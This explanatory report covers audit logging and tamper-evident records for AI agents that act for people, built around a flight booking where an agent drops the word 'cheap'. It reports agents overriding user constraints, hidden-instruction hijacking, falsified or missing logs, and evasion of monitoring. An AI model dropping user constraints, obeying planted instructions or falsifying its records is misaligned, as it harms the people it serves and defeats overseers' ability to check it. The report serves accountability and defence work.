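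The traveller's app might create the identifier when the traveller types the request. The traveller's agent includes it in its message to the agency's agent, which includes it in its message to the airline's agent. The agents can put the identifier in an extra line of the web request or inside an access token. Each message also carries the number of the record that led to it, the identifier of the agent now acting, and the name or pseudonym of whoever that agent acts for.

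The trace identifier shows which records belong to the same task, and the reference to an earlier record shows which step led to which. If the traveller's agent had asked two agencies for offers, all the records would share one trace identifier, but only one chain of references would lead to the ticket.

The draft proposes four types of record. An interaction record contains a prompt, an answer, an approval, a refusal or a message between two agents. An action record covers an act in an outside system, such as a sale, and comes from the point where the act took effect. A delegation record lists who gave authority to whom and within what limits. An authorisation transition record shows a change in permissions and what triggered it.

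Companies already pass trace identifiers between their own servers. According to draft minutes of a July 2026 IETF session on agent communication, one participant pointed out that this works in closed environments but not in open ones. A company can configure all its servers to pass the identifier on, but an airline can't make a stranger's agent do the same. The agent may drop the identifier or start a new one, which splits the record of the interaction in two. An existing web standard for trace identifiers could serve as a basis, but Kühlewind and Birkholz say it would need extensions for identity, delegation and permissions.

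Another participant argued that auditing is worth building only if someone can establish who was responsible for an agent, and that short-lived credentials don't identify a lasting owner. A registry of principals, like the one Hadfield and colleagues propose, could identify one.

### The flight, record by record

The table shows the case where the traveller allowed any cabin up to €900, assuming that both sides record each message they exchange. It uses plain words because the draft's field names are still placeholders. Every record also contains a time, the identifier of whoever acted, and a trace identifier shared by all the records.

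| No. | Type | Recorded by | Follows | Main contents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Interaction | Traveller's app | None | Prompt: "Book me a cheap flight to Lisbon on Friday" |
| 2 | Authorisation transition | Traveller's app | 1 | Before: search only. After: search and buy one ticket, any cabin, up to €900. Trigger: traveller's approval |
| 3 | Delegation | Traveller's agent | 2 | To: agency's agent. Scope: buy one ticket, any cabin, up to €900. Expires: 18:00 |
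| 4 | Interaction | Traveller's agent and agency's agent | 3 | Message: "One seat to Lisbon on Friday" |
| 5 | Interaction | Agency's agent and airline's agent | 4 | Request: "One seat to Lisbon on Friday". Offer: business class, €850, non-cancellable |
| 6 | Action | Airline | 5 | Operation: sell ticket. Actor: agency's agent. On behalf of: traveller. Price: €850 |

The court can start with the sale in record 6 and follow the references back to the traveller's prompt. The word "cheap" appears in record 1 but not in record 4, so the traveller's own agent dropped it.

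*Auditable Agents* (2026) puts this kind of search in general terms. It describes each step of an agent's work as

*s* = (type, input, output, time, context)

and links the step to a chain of responsibility that leads back to the principal. The court is looking for the first step whose input contains the word "cheap" and whose output doesn't. An audit record is only a partial view of such steps. If the traveller's app had kept the prompt but neither agent had kept the message in record 4, the court couldn't make the comparison.

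The agency and the airline received a request for any seat on Friday and sold one within the limit. Based on these records, the traveller's refund claim is strongest against the company that provided the traveller's agent. The approval in record 2 complicates the claim, but it only set a spending limit, and the traveller had still asked for something cheap.

That company might reply that its agent did write "cheap" and that the agency deleted the word. Records from both sides matter in such a dispute. The agency's copy supports its account, and if the traveller's agent signed the message, the court can check which wording it signed.

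Other faults would leave different traces. If "cheap" appeared in record 4 but not in the agency's request in record 5, the agency's agent would have dropped the word. If the airline had offered an economy seat for €210 and the agency's agent had still ordered business class, the records would show a bad choice, though the court might need the agency's contracts to find out whether commission explained it. If the airline's agent had left cheaper seats out of its reply, the messages would look normal, and only the airline's own record of its seat search could reveal the fault.

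In this example, nobody asked the traveller about the non-cancellable fare. Kühlewind and Birkholz would let records show when an agent should have referred an action to a person but didn't. Someone would first have to define which purchases need a person's approval.

Changes in authority matter more when a task takes days. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for Australia's industry department, gives the example of an agent buying server hardware. The buyer authorises $20,000, then lowers the limit to $10,000 partway through the negotiation. The agent checked its limit only at the start, so it agrees to a price above the new limit. A log of that first check would make the purchase look authorised, but an authorisation transition record would show that the limit had already fallen.

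Even complete records may not identify one agent at fault. Reid and colleagues distinguish missing records from two harder problems, one where the decisive step is hard to recognise and one where there is no decisive step. Suppose the traveller's agent had changed "cheap" to "affordable", the agency's agent had changed that to "reasonably priced", and the airline's agent had offered a business-class seat that was reasonably priced for business class. Each step would be small, and the three agents would share the fault.

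Companies with identical records can also understand an obligation differently. *From Conversations to Commitments* (2026), which proposes signed records shared between agents and businesses, warns of this problem. Reid and colleagues suggest that companies agree on definitions in advance, and that both agents state the terms in a structured form before committing to a deal.

### Records kept by the agent, the counterparty or a third party

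The traveller's agent can best record the whole task because it has the prompt, the pages it read and the messages it sent. In *InterSAGE* (2026), a proposed protocol for connecting agents, the agent's software signs a log entry for every action, using a private key kept in a protected part of the software that the AI model can't reach. An attacker who hijacks the model through hidden instructions therefore can't forge entries about earlier actions.

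This doesn't protect against the person who controls the computer. MJ Rathbun's operator could have changed the software, deleted the records or never switched recording on. Kühlewind and Birkholz accept that an agent's own records are useful, but say such records can't by themselves prove anything to an outsider who doesn't trust the agent.

A counterparty can record the requests it receives without relying on the agent's account. In *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026), the organisation that receives a request checks the sender's certificate and logs each action it allows. Each entry identifies the requesting agent, the model, the time and the tool used, and contains a hash of the request's details. The organisation signs each entry. If the agency kept such a log, it would have an entry for the order even if the traveller's agent had kept nothing. But it would also have to store the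 order itself, because the order can't be recovered from the hash.

However, the agency can't see the traveller's original prompt, and it might leave out an entry that showed it was at fault.

An independent recorder has less reason to favour either side. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) describes a case in which one organisation's agent delegates a task to another's, the task causes harm, and the two organisations disagree about whether anyone authorised it. A neutral party must be able to check who asked whom without trusting either organisation. Kühlewind and Birkholz propose an auditing service that puts the parties' records into a standard form and signs them with its own key. They also allow the company that runs an agent to act as its recorder, which is easier to set up but means the recorder could collude with the agent.

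An independent service that sees the messages as they pass can record them itself. If it only receives reports from the companies, it can prove what each company reported and when, but not that the reports were true. Similarly, Reid and colleagues note that a signed record commits the signer to one account of an action but doesn't prove that the action happened.

Kühlewind and Birkholz describe a cheaper arrangement, in which each agent has its own store of records and sends copies to the stores of the agents it deals with. The traveller's agent would send record 4 to the agency along with the message, over the same connection. This arrangement needs no new organisation, but it requires more trust in the companies that run the agents.

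Matching records are stronger evidence when the parties have opposing interests. The provider of the traveller's agent would benefit if the message contained "cheap", and the agency would benefit if it didn't, so if both have the same text, a court has good reason to believe it. Comparing records is less reliable if one company runs both agents, since it could alter both copies. Techniques that make later alterations detectable reduce this risk, and attestation can provide evidence of what software was running when a record was made.

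### A common format for agent conversations

The six records show where the word "cheap" disappeared but not why. The traveller's agent may have misread the request, its provider may have instructed it to prefer a certain agency, or a web page may have contained hidden instructions. To find out, an investigator needs to see what happened inside the session.

Providers already store much of this, but in formats of their own. Birkholz, Heldt and Steele (2026), in *Verifiable Agent Conversation Records*, propose a common format that existing logs could be translated into. Kühlewind and Birkholz name it as the main candidate for recording conversations between users and agents. It divides a session into entries with a time and one of six types:

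| Type of entry | What it might contain in the flight case |
|---|---|
| User | The traveller's request for a cheap flight |
| Assistant | The agent's reply that it will look for one |
| Reasoning | A note that the price doesn't matter below €900 |
| Tool call | The message to the agency's agent |
| Tool result | The agency's offer, or a web page the agent read |
| System event | The start or end of the session |

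The investigator would have a strong lead if the tool results just before the agent's message included a web page with hidden instructions. If the reasoning entry treated €900 as the traveller's budget, a misunderstanding would be more likely. For attacks that use hidden instructions, *Agent Flight Recorder* also calls for a link between each action and the retrieved text that influenced it.

The reasoning entry contains text that some models write while working on a task, and the format includes it only where it is available. Birkholz and colleagues warn that this text may differ from the reasoning that led to the action. The entry can therefore suggest an explanation but can't prove one. The tool calls are better evidence, because a counterparty may have its own copy.

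The finished record is signed, so investigators can still rely on it after several parties have handled it. Birkholz and colleagues compared 11 sets of rules and guidelines, including those for payment cards and US government cloud services, and designed the format around the logging requirements that most of them share. *Verifiable Agent Conversations* (2026), an earlier version of the draft, recommends keeping records for at least 12 months, which would be ample for a traveller who complains within weeks.

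In slides for an IETF meeting, Birkholz and colleagues summed up the problem as "Agent says it did X. Did it really?" Their format makes an agent's account easier to read and compare, but an investigator still has to check the account against someone else's records to find out whether it is true.

### Logging within and between organisations

Reid and colleagues describe how the necessary controls change as more organisations become involved. When one organisation runs all the agents, it can log each agent's actions, messages, intermediate results and relevant context. It should also give every running instance its own identifier.

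The organisation also has to record whom each agent was working for. Reid and colleagues warn that this information can be lost when several people's agents share one account, or when one agent serves many people and the log doesn't include the person behind each task. For example, if the agency used one shared account for all its agents, the airline's record would identify only the agency. Reid and colleagues think existing technology can solve these problems.

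When organisations work together under agreed rules, each still logs its own agents, and the logs have to fit together. Reid and colleagues recommend three controls:

- a shared identity system that lets any participant check which principal an agent belongs to
- a shared log in which participants can detect changes made by others
- a signature from each participant on its own part of the record

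A travel marketplace could impose these conditions on every agency and airline that wanted to sell through it, and require them to report incidents to one another. A traveller's agent that found a travel agency through a web search wouldn't be covered by any such agreement. In these open settings, no organisation has the authority to issue identities to all agents, and there is no obvious issuer for agents that people run on their own computers. Reid and colleagues conclude that log entries in such settings can't be reliably tied to particular agents, except among participants who have chosen compatible standards.

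The report is a framework for managing risk and doesn't test the controls on a real dispute. Its recommendations still fit well with the IETF draft, which would provide the common record types and trace identifier that a shared log needs.

### Limits of the records

Kühlewind and Birkholz concede that their design leaves three problems unsolved. The first is that a service may refuse to record what happened on its side. If the airline kept no records, the agency's copy of record 5 would still show the request and the offer, but nobody could find out whether the airline's agent had concealed cheaper seats.

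The design also fails if the operators in every role collude, because they can falsify their records so that they all agree. An honest participant's record would contradict the false ones, so the traveller is better off if independent companies run the agents.

Finally, the records don't make the AI model behind an agent pursue what its user wants. An auditor might discover that an agent repeatedly chose expensive fares, but only after people had paid for them. Kühlewind and Birkholz designed the system for investigations after the fact and leave real-time enforcement out of its scope. Agents may also convey meaning to one another that a log does not reveal.

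### Progress towards a standard

In May 2026 Kühlewind asked the IETF for a session on forming a working group, with Birkholz and Pam Dingle of Microsoft as fellow proponents. The group would develop extensions to existing web protocols and a common data model for the records. The request's public history shows that the IETF declined it on 6 July but includes no reason.

Agreeing on the scope of such work can be difficult. In informal polls at the July session on agent communication, participants favoured forming a working group by 154 to 51 but rejected its proposed scope by 124 to 38.

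The audit proposal got its session at the IETF's 127th meeting, in San Francisco in November 2026. The agenda excluded presentations of draft solutions but gave Kühlewind ten minutes to outline the architecture. Three other speakers were to present uses for consumers, for companies that set up cloud services, and for auditing audio and text. The agenda then allotted half an hour to discussing the scope and charter and ten minutes to closing questions. The IETF does not appear to have published minutes or a decision by early December.

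The architecture is still an individual draft, not a formal standard. It expires on 11 March 2027 unless Kühlewind and Birkholz publish a new version or the IETF adopts it.

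## Making the records hard to alter or hide

Once the traveller complains, the company that provides the traveller's agent has a motive to change its records. It could add "cheap" to its copy of the message to the agency, or delete the message. The company's own signature wouldn't prevent this, because the company has the key and can sign the new version with the old date.

Most software for running agents doesn't protect against such changes. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examined 16 agent frameworks and found none that keeps a record an outsider can check without trusting the software that wrote it. The best three kept logs that were only ever added to, but the frameworks wrote those logs themselves.

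### Hash chains

In a hash chain, each new hash covers both a record and the hash before it. For the six records of the flight purchase,

*h*₁ = Hash(record 1), *h*₂ = Hash(*h*₁, record 2), …, *h*₆ = Hash(*h*₅, record 6).

If the company later edits record 4, *h*₄ changes, and so do *h*₅ and *h*₆. Anyone who saved *h*₆ on the day of the sale can recompute the chain and see that something has changed. Deleting a record or swapping two has the same effect.

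Without that saved copy, the company can edit record 4 and recompute every later hash in a fraction of a second. *aiAuthZ* (2026), which describes a system for controlling what agents may do, acknowledges that such a rewrite can be detected only by comparing the log with a hash stored elsewhere. The last record is even easier to edit because no later hash depends on it. *Agent Flight Recorder* tested edits at ten positions in a log of 10,000 entries, and a hash chain exposed every edit except the one to the final entry.

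Long chains are also slow to check. To prove that one record belongs to a chain of a billion, the company might have to supply data from hundreds of millions of later records.

### A Merkle tree with four records

A Merkle tree makes this proof much shorter by combining hashes in pairs. Take four records from the flight: the delegation, the message to the agency, the airline's offer and the sale. Real hashes have up to 78 digits, so suppose instead that these records have the hashes 12, 45, 70 and 31, and that a toy function combines two hashes:

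Hash(*a*, *b*) = 3*a* + 5*b* (modulo 97).

The log's operator combines the first pair, then the second pair, then the two results:

- delegation and message: Hash(12, 45) = 261, which leaves 67
- offer and sale: Hash(70, 31) = 365, which leaves 74
- all four: Hash(67, 74) = 571, which leaves 86

The last number is the root of the tree. The operator signs it and publishes it with the number of records.

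To prove that the message was in the log, the operator gives the court the numbers 12 and 74. The court hashes the message itself and gets 45. It then computes Hash(12, 45) = 67 and Hash(67, 74) = 86, which matches the published root. If the company had added the word "cheap" to the message, its hash might be 46. The court would then get Hash(12, 46) = 72 and Hash(72, 74) = 4, and would know that the message was not the one in the log. A forger could easily find numbers that make an altered message match the root with the toy function, but not with SHA-256.

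The numbers 12 and 74 form an inclusion proof. Doubling the number of records adds one hash to the proof, so the proof for a log of *n* records contains about log₂(*n*) hashes. *Right to History* (Zhang, 2026) reports proofs of 448 bytes for a log of 10,000 entries, which is 14 hashes of 32 bytes each. For a billion records, the proof would contain 30 hashes, or 960 bytes.

### Logs that show different histories

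The log's root changes as the log grows, and the operator could replace old records at the same time. A consistency proof shows that the old log is still the beginning of the new one. Suppose four more records arrive, and their hashes combine to 50. The new root is Hash(86, 50) = 508, which leaves 23. Someone who saved the old root, 86, asks the operator for the 50, repeats the calculation and compares the result with the new published root. With a real hash function, an operator who had rewritten the first four records couldn't find a number that made the calculation work. Logs of other sizes may need more hashes, but the number of hashes grows only with log₂(*n*).

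A dishonest operator could instead keep two trees, one with "cheap" in the message and one without, and show the first to the court and the second to the agency. The court's and the agency's checks would both succeed, because each tree is internally consistent. In *Agent Flight Recorder*'s tests, hash chains and Merkle trees alone exposed none of these split histories, while comparing the roots with copies published elsewhere exposed all of them.

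Outside witnesses can make this comparison. A witness keeps the last root it saw and signs a new one only after checking a consistency proof between the two. The court and the agency would accept only roots that enough witnesses had signed. Witnesses also have to compare roots with one another, or the operator could show one tree to half of them and the other tree to the rest. Two different roots for the same number of records, both signed by the operator, prove misconduct. But witnesses who collude with the operator can sign both versions.

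Companies that haven't agreed on any witness can publish the root on a public blockchain. *Agent Flight Recorder* estimates that publishing one root per 100 events would cost $6,885 for 100,000 events on Ethereum and $2.30 on a network built on top of it. The operator can still change anything it has recorded since the last published root. At one event per second, that would be up to 100 seconds of records.

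### Signed receipts

Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, in *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains*, define a standard for logs of this kind, called SCITT. They designed it for statements about software, such as who built a program and which flaws it has, but a log can accept other signed statements. If the agency used one for its record of the traveller's message, the process would be:

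1. The agency signs the record, or a hash of it, and submits it to the log service.
2. The service checks the signature and applies its published rules for admission.
3. It adds the record to its log.
4. It returns a receipt, which contains an inclusion proof and the service's signature.

Anyone who trusts the service's public key can check the receipt without contacting the service. The agency can also register the same record with several services, so it doesn't depend on just one. Microsoft already uses receipts like this for signed code.

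The receipt shows that the record existed by the time of registration, but the agency could have written it an hour or a month earlier. Kühlewind and Birkholz propose registering important records before they leave the systems that produced them, or as soon as the network allows. A company would then have little time to find out that a purchase had gone wrong and change the record before registering it.

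*AGTP Transparency Log Protocol* (Hood, 2026) applies SCITT receipts to agents' identities in the proposed Agent Transfer Protocol (AGTP). Its log records the creation, suspension, reinstatement, deprecation and revocation of an agent's identity. The platform that issues the identities signs the entries, so an agent can't forge its own history. In the flight case, such a log could show that the agency's agent had a valid identity on the day of the sale, but it wouldn't contain the messages or the order.

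The platform also runs the log, so a dishonest platform could register an agent that doesn't exist, leave out a real one or backdate an entry. Hood recommends witnesses but leaves their procedures to a later version. An agent's identifier is the hash of its identity document, and the log entry must contain both. This step looks impossible as written, because the document must already include the receipt for that entry. The draft dates from May 2026 and was due to expire on 27 November.

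### Certificate Transparency

The best-established example of such a log is Certificate Transparency, which covers the certificates that browsers use to recognise websites. Companies called certificate authorities issue these certificates, and a careless or hacked authority can issue one for somebody else's website. Authorities therefore submit certificates to public logs, and the main browsers reject any certificate that lacks evidence of having been logged. Website owners can search the logs for certificates they never requested.

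In 2015 Google learned from these logs that Symantec, then a leading authority, had issued a certificate for google.com without permission. But the logs expose wrongful acts only if someone checks them, and other cases went unnoticed for longer. Between February 2024 and August 2025, the Croatian authority Fina issued 12 certificates for 1.1.1.1, the address of a Cloudflare service. The certificates were in the logs, but Cloudflare learned of them only in September 2025, although it sells a product that watches for such certificates.

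The browsers' rule makes an unlogged certificate almost useless, but no equivalent rule stops an airline from selling a ticket to an agent without registering anything. A bank or card network could create a similar incentive by refusing to pay for agents' orders that came without a receipt. Letting the public search the records would be harder to copy, because few travellers want strangers to read their bookings.

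### Attestation

A log service can issue a valid receipt for a record from tampered software. Attestation provides evidence about the software. In the strongest form, a protected part of the computer's hardware hashes the program and its configuration and signs the result with a key that the computer's owner can't extract. A verifier checks the signature and compares the hash with the approved version's hash. The record includes this evidence or a reference to it.

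A record can be both attested and logged. Kühlewind and Birkholz explain that attestation is for checking whether the record is authentic, and the log is for checking whether it existed as claimed. They also allow a company to sign its own statement about its software, but a court then has to trust the company.

Attestation could show whether the airline's agent was running the version declared in the Agent Name Service's log, but not whether that version treated customers fairly, since approved software can also drop the word "cheap".

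*Agent Flight Recorder* suggests, as future work, attesting the gateway through which an agent's actions pass, which would make it harder for a company to switch off recording unnoticed. The evidence would still depend on the hardware being secure, because someone who extracted the signing key could produce valid attestations for altered software.

Without such hardware, the owner of a computer can stop or alter the log on it. Zhang's system, PunkGo, records what agents do on a user's own machine and prevents them from changing the record. But someone with full control of the machine could stop PunkGo, edit the stored records and rebuild the tree. The change would be detectable only if an outsider had kept an earlier root of the tree.

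### What the protection costs

Computing the hashes and signatures takes very little time. The table includes Sello, a system from *Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026). In Sello, the service an agent contacts signs a receipt for each request.

| System | What the test measured | Median time | Data |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Agent Flight Recorder* | Recording one event with a hash chain and Merkle tree | 0.048 ms | 512 bytes per event |
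| Sello (Figuera) | Encrypting and signing one receipt | 0.45 ms | 467 bytes per receipt |
| PunkGo (Zhang) | Processing one agent action | Under 1.3 ms | 448 bytes per inclusion proof, at 10,000 entries |

The systems do different amounts of work, so these figures don't show which is most efficient. They also leave out the time it takes to send data to an outside log, though a company can do this in the background. In *Agent Flight Recorder*'s test, plain logging took 0.020 milliseconds and 272 bytes per event, so the protection roughly doubled both. About one event in a hundred took around 30 milliseconds, because the system had to prepare a signed root for the blockchain.

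Dai and colleagues kept a second copy of everything an agent reads and writes, stored outside the agent's software. This copy needed at least 1.08 times as much storage as the original records, but their own version took 2.78 times as much as the originals because two of the programs they tested rewrote their whole file at every step.

### False and missing records

Hash chains, trees and receipts protect a record only after it is made. Dai and colleagues demonstrated this by adding a hash chain to the records of aider, a program that runs coding agents, and making aider falsify those records as it ran. The hash chain verified in all 28 runs, including 14 in which aider left out the AI model's reply and 14 in which it inserted a sentence the model had never written.

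Records can also be incomplete without any intent to deceive. When a model asked for several actions at once, SWE-agent, another widely used program, rejected the reply and recorded neither the reply nor the rejection. This and a similar fault left gaps in the records of 19 of 28 runs with one model, and nothing in those records showed that anything was missing.

Careful reading is a weak defence against tampering. Dai and colleagues made one alteration to each of 115 records and mixed the altered records with the originals. The AI model with the fewest false alarms detected 49% of the alterations, and panels of three people detected 37%.

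Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, explains the problem with an invented example. A firm claims that a person approves every email with an attachment that its agent sends to outsiders. The agent's signed log passes verification and lists three such emails, but the firm's mail server shows four. The agent may have sent the fourth without logging it, the log may have lost the entry, or a person may have sent it from the same account. The signed log would look the same in all these cases, so checking it alone cannot establish that it is complete, however strong the cryptography. The firm's claim is easier to disprove, since one such email from the agent is enough if it is missing from a complete list of approvals.

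### Receipts on both sides

The mail server exposed the gap because the agent didn't control it. Companies can get similar protection by exchanging receipts. In the flight case, the traveller's agent would sign its message *m* and send it to the agency, and the agency would return

receipt = Sign(agency's private key, Hash(*m*), time).

If the agent's provider later deletes the message, the agency still has a copy with the agent's signature. If the agency deletes it, the provider can show the court the message and the agency's receipt. If the provider adds "cheap" to its copy, that copy's hash no longer matches the one in the receipt. Neither company can hide the message alone, but they could agree to delete it.

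The agency might also accept the message but refuse to send a receipt. The traveller's agent could protect itself by withholding payment until the receipt arrives.

Sello would let the traveller find the receipts without relying on the agent's provider. The agency encrypts each receipt so that only the traveller can read it, then publishes it in a transparency log, where the traveller can look it up. Figuera points out that the log's operator could return only ten of twenty receipts, and all ten would verify. To guard against this, the traveller can search a full copy of the log, or services can send each receipt to several logs. An agent that never contacts a participating service leaves no receipts. No service had adopted Sello when Figuera wrote in May 2026.

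Dai and colleagues tested how well a second record, kept outside the agent, exposes alterations. It contained everything that passed between the agent's software and the AI model, along with the programs the agent started. They compared the two records for items that appeared in only one. In a test with rules fixed in advance, this exposed 64 of 66 alterations, with no false alarms on 84 unaltered records. The company that supplied the model had its own copies of all 708 exchanges, and these matched the outside record exactly. A court might therefore get a second account from that company, if it still had its copies, even when the agent's operator had kept nothing.

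A missing receipt helps an investigation only if someone notices that it is missing. *Policy-Controlled Offline-Verifiable Accountability for Cross-Organization Agent Messaging* (2026) tested software that checks receipts between organisations. The software accepted messages with missing receipts 100 times, always under settings that made receipts optional. If the airline also makes receipts optional, an operator who wants to leave no trace can choose not to ask for one.

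## Inspecting the records without exposing users

Suppose the traveller's full request was "Book me a cheap flight to Lisbon on Friday. My father is having an operation, so I can go up to €900, but don't use the joint account." A browsing history would show only that somebody had looked at flights to Lisbon. The agent's record would show what the traveller wanted, why, and how much they could spend, and possibly a hint of trouble at home.

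The agent may also have read the traveller's calendar and email to find a suitable time, so its record can include messages from people who have never used an agent. If the model wrote down its reasoning, the record may also contain guesses about the traveller, such as that they are short of money. Kühlewind and Birkholz acknowledge these risks in their audit draft and suggest several ways to hide what records contain, though each leaves something visible.

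### What the audit draft hides

Far more people may be able to read a transparency log than took part in the conversation it records. Kühlewind and Birkholz therefore want companies to be able to register only a hash of the conversation and keep the text elsewhere, under their own access rules. They recommend the same for whatever an agent's tools return, such as an email or a page of fares.

The log entry still shows that an interaction took place, and when. If a fertility clinic signs an entry at 10:02, someone who saw a colleague pick up her phone at that moment may guess that she was contacting the clinic. The clinic could hide the exact times by registering its records once an hour, but it would then have up to an hour to change a record before registering it.

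A hashed birth date is even easier to guess than a hashed phone number, since a century contains only about 36,500 dates. Longer records can also be guessable. With 500 destinations, 365 dates, four cabins and 2,000 whole-euro prices, there are 1.46 billion possible ticket orders. A computer testing ten million hashes a second would try them all in under two and a half minutes.

The remedy is to add a salt, as the EU wallet does, which the company would keep with the text. A random 128-bit salt has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values. The draft's privacy section doesn't mention salts.

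When a record has to include the data itself, a company could encrypt the data so that a particular auditor can read it but the agency storing the record can't. This protects the traveller from the agency, but a thief who stole the auditor's key could read everything that companies had encrypted with the matching public key. Dividing the key among several holders would reduce this risk. Somebody also has to choose the auditor before anything goes wrong, and a court in another country would need that auditor's help to read the data.

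The trace identifier needs protection too, because companies that receive the same one can match their records of the traveller. Kühlewind and Birkholz suggest encrypting it for an auditor, or giving each service a different identifier where nobody needs to link the records. In the flight case the court needs to link them, so somebody would have to keep a list of which identifiers belong together. As with pseudonyms, companies could still match many orders by their details.

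The information that agents pass along also reveals how work is organised. A supplier that receives a request from a company's purchasing agent might see from the delegation chain that agents for the legal and finance departments had already handled it, and conclude that the company was ready to sign. The trace identifier shows roughly how large the task is, and the references between records show its structure. Kühlewind and Birkholz point out that people already use similar data from ordinary computer systems to profile accounts and plan attacks.

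Under one proposal, the purchasing company would replace the chain with an opaque label when a request leaves its systems, and keep the key to that label only in its own records. The supplier then couldn't see who was involved, but it might still learn the size and structure of the task, because the label replaces only the chain. An investigator would also depend on the purchasing company to explain the label, and that company may be the one under investigation.

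### Opening one chain of records

An investigator with a warrant can open particular records without opening the rest. In the flight case, the court could order each company to hand over every record that carries a particular trace identifier.

Kühlewind and Birkholz suggest developing a search tool that could find records by session, task, principal, agent, tool or time. The search term largely determines how many people a search exposes. A search for one task returns one booking, while a search for one principal returns everything that person's agents have done. A search by tool and time could return everyone who bought a ticket that morning. A warrant that specifies only the purpose of an investigation would let the investigator choose the search term.

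*The Governance Audit Record (GAR) for Agentic AI Systems* (Sato, 2026), an individual's draft submitted to the IETF, proposes giving outside auditors read access to a limited set of records for a limited time. The system logs when access is granted or withdrawn. However, the company that runs the system decides which auditors get access, so the arrangement suits inspections the company agrees to better than ones it opposes.

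Opening only selected records exposes few people, but somebody first has to suspect a problem. A traveller who overpays by €40 may never notice, so no court would open the records.

### A million false alarms

Software could instead screen every record for signs of harm. Suppose it screens a billion interactions, of which 1,000 are harmful. It detects 99% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones:

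correct flags = 1,000 × 0.99 = 990

false flags = 999,999,000 × 0.001 ≈ 1,000,000

The software classifies 99.9% of interactions correctly, but only about one in 1,000 of its flags is correct. If reviewers spent five minutes on each flag, they would need 83,000 hours, or a year's work for about 42 people. They would spend nearly all of that time reading the records of people who had done nothing wrong.

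These numbers are invented, but the problem arises whenever harm is rare. For half the flags to be correct, the software could wrongly flag only about one harmless interaction in a million. A second program with the same error rates would cut the list to about 980 correct flags and 1,000 false ones if its errors were independent of the first program's. They probably wouldn't be, because both programs would probably flag an agent that researches poisons for a novelist.

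Screening works better on a smaller group in which harm is more common. If 500 of a million large payments are fraudulent, the same software produces 495 correct flags and about 1,000 false ones, so about one flag in three is correct. A bank could reasonably check all the flagged payments by phoning the customers.

The consequences of a false flag also depend on who receives it. A provider that screens its own records may delay a payment for an hour, whereas a police force may open an investigation. If only an outside auditor can decrypt the records, either the auditor would have to run the screening software or it would have to run before the records are encrypted.

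### Patterns without individual conversations

Some misuse can't be seen in any single conversation. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, found and banned a network of automated accounts that were using its free service to write spam for search engines. It found them with a tool that groups conversations by subject. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes the tool in detail.

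Clio uses an AI model to read each conversation and answer set questions about it, such as what task the user wanted done. It converts the answers into lists of numbers, which are close together when the answers have similar meanings, and sorts them into groups. A model then writes a title and summary for each group. Analysts see these summaries but not the conversations.

Clio has four layers of privacy protection. It instructs the model to leave out private details when it summarises a conversation, and again when it describes a group of conversations. Clio discards groups with too few accounts or conversations. Finally, a model reads the summaries and removes any group that still contains private information.

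To test Clio's accuracy, Tamkin and colleagues generated 19,476 artificial chats on known subjects. Clio placed 94% in the right category, compared with 5% for random guessing. In a privacy test on 5,000 real conversations, none of the final groups contained private information. Analysing 100,000 conversations cost about $49.

Anthropic has since renamed the tool Anthropic Insights and let three outside research groups use it, as it reports in *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026). Each group chose its own questions and received results from about 250,000 conversations. One group, the AI evaluator METR, studied sessions with Anthropic's coding agent, so the method already works on some agents' records.

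The privacy protections make mistakes harder to find, because researchers can't read a conversation to check whether Clio put it in the right category. The outside groups first tried their questions on public chats, but some questions that worked there gave misleading results on Claude users' conversations. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) warns that a model asked to criticise every conversation will find something to criticise in all of them. If a regulator asked what the agent did wrong in each flight booking, the model would therefore report a fault in every one, unless it could answer "nothing".

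### Attempts to identify people from the summaries

Before publishing the three groups' data, Anthropic gave it to privacy specialists at Imperial College London, who had two weeks to try to identify users. They couldn't identify anyone, but they linked one group of conversations to a popular open-source project because the summary repeated some of the project's distinctive wording. Anthropic plans to require substantially more users per group.

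In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) tested a stronger attacker, who knows a few facts about the target and can plant conversations in the data. They added invented medical chats to 1,000 real chats from a public dataset, then ran their own copy of Clio on the combined set. The attacker could recover the patient's disease from up to 65% of the invented chats with almost no errors, depending on which AI models the copy used.

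The attack succeeded less often on larger collections of chats. With Claude models and an attacker who knew five symptoms, it succeeded for 26% of targets among 1,000 chats and 2% among 100,000. The model meant to catch private information approved all 163 summaries that revealed a disease.

Anthropic considers such an attack possible but impractical. It reveals a study's dates only afterwards, and the planted conversations would have to be randomly selected from a very large number of chats, then pass human review. Annamalai and colleagues reply that outside researchers, or people who know them, could learn a study's design in advance. Regular reports to a regulator would also make the timing easier to predict. One of the three researchers, Peter Kairouz, works at Google and helped develop its alternative to Clio, but this doesn't account for the test results.

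### A mathematical limit on what statistics reveal

Google's alternative uses differential privacy, which limits how much any one record can affect what a company publishes. Let *M* be the method of producing the statistics, and let *D* and *D*′ be two sets of records that differ by a single record. The method is (*ε*, *δ*)-differentially private if, for every set *S* of possible results,

Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ *e*^*ε* × Pr[*M*(*D*′) ∈ *S*] + *δ*.

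Ignoring *δ*, which is very small, including the traveller's record can make a result at most about 11% more likely if *ε* is 0.1. If *ε* is 10, it can make a result up to about 22,000 times more likely, so the guarantee is very weak.

The usual way to achieve differential privacy is to add random noise to published figures. Suppose 1,240 travellers asked for a cheap ticket and got business class. A regulator who wanted *ε* = 0.1 would publish a number that was typically off by about ten, which hardly matters for a count that large. But if an agent had sent three travellers' passport details to a stranger, the same noise would hide it. Differential privacy therefore works better for finding common problems than rare ones, even when the rare ones are serious.

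Google researchers applied this idea to a simplified version of Clio in *Urania* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025). Urania adds noise when it groups the conversations, when it counts the size of each group, and when it counts keywords from a fixed list. A model then writes each summary from the keywords alone. The table shows how many of the topics found by the version without privacy protection also appeared in Urania's results.

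| Privacy setting | *ε* for grouping | *ε* for keywords | Topics kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | No limit | No limit | 91% |
| Very low | 10 | 5 | 72% |
| Low | 8 | 4 | 46% |
| Medium | 4 | 2 | 27% |
| High | 2 | 1 | 8% |

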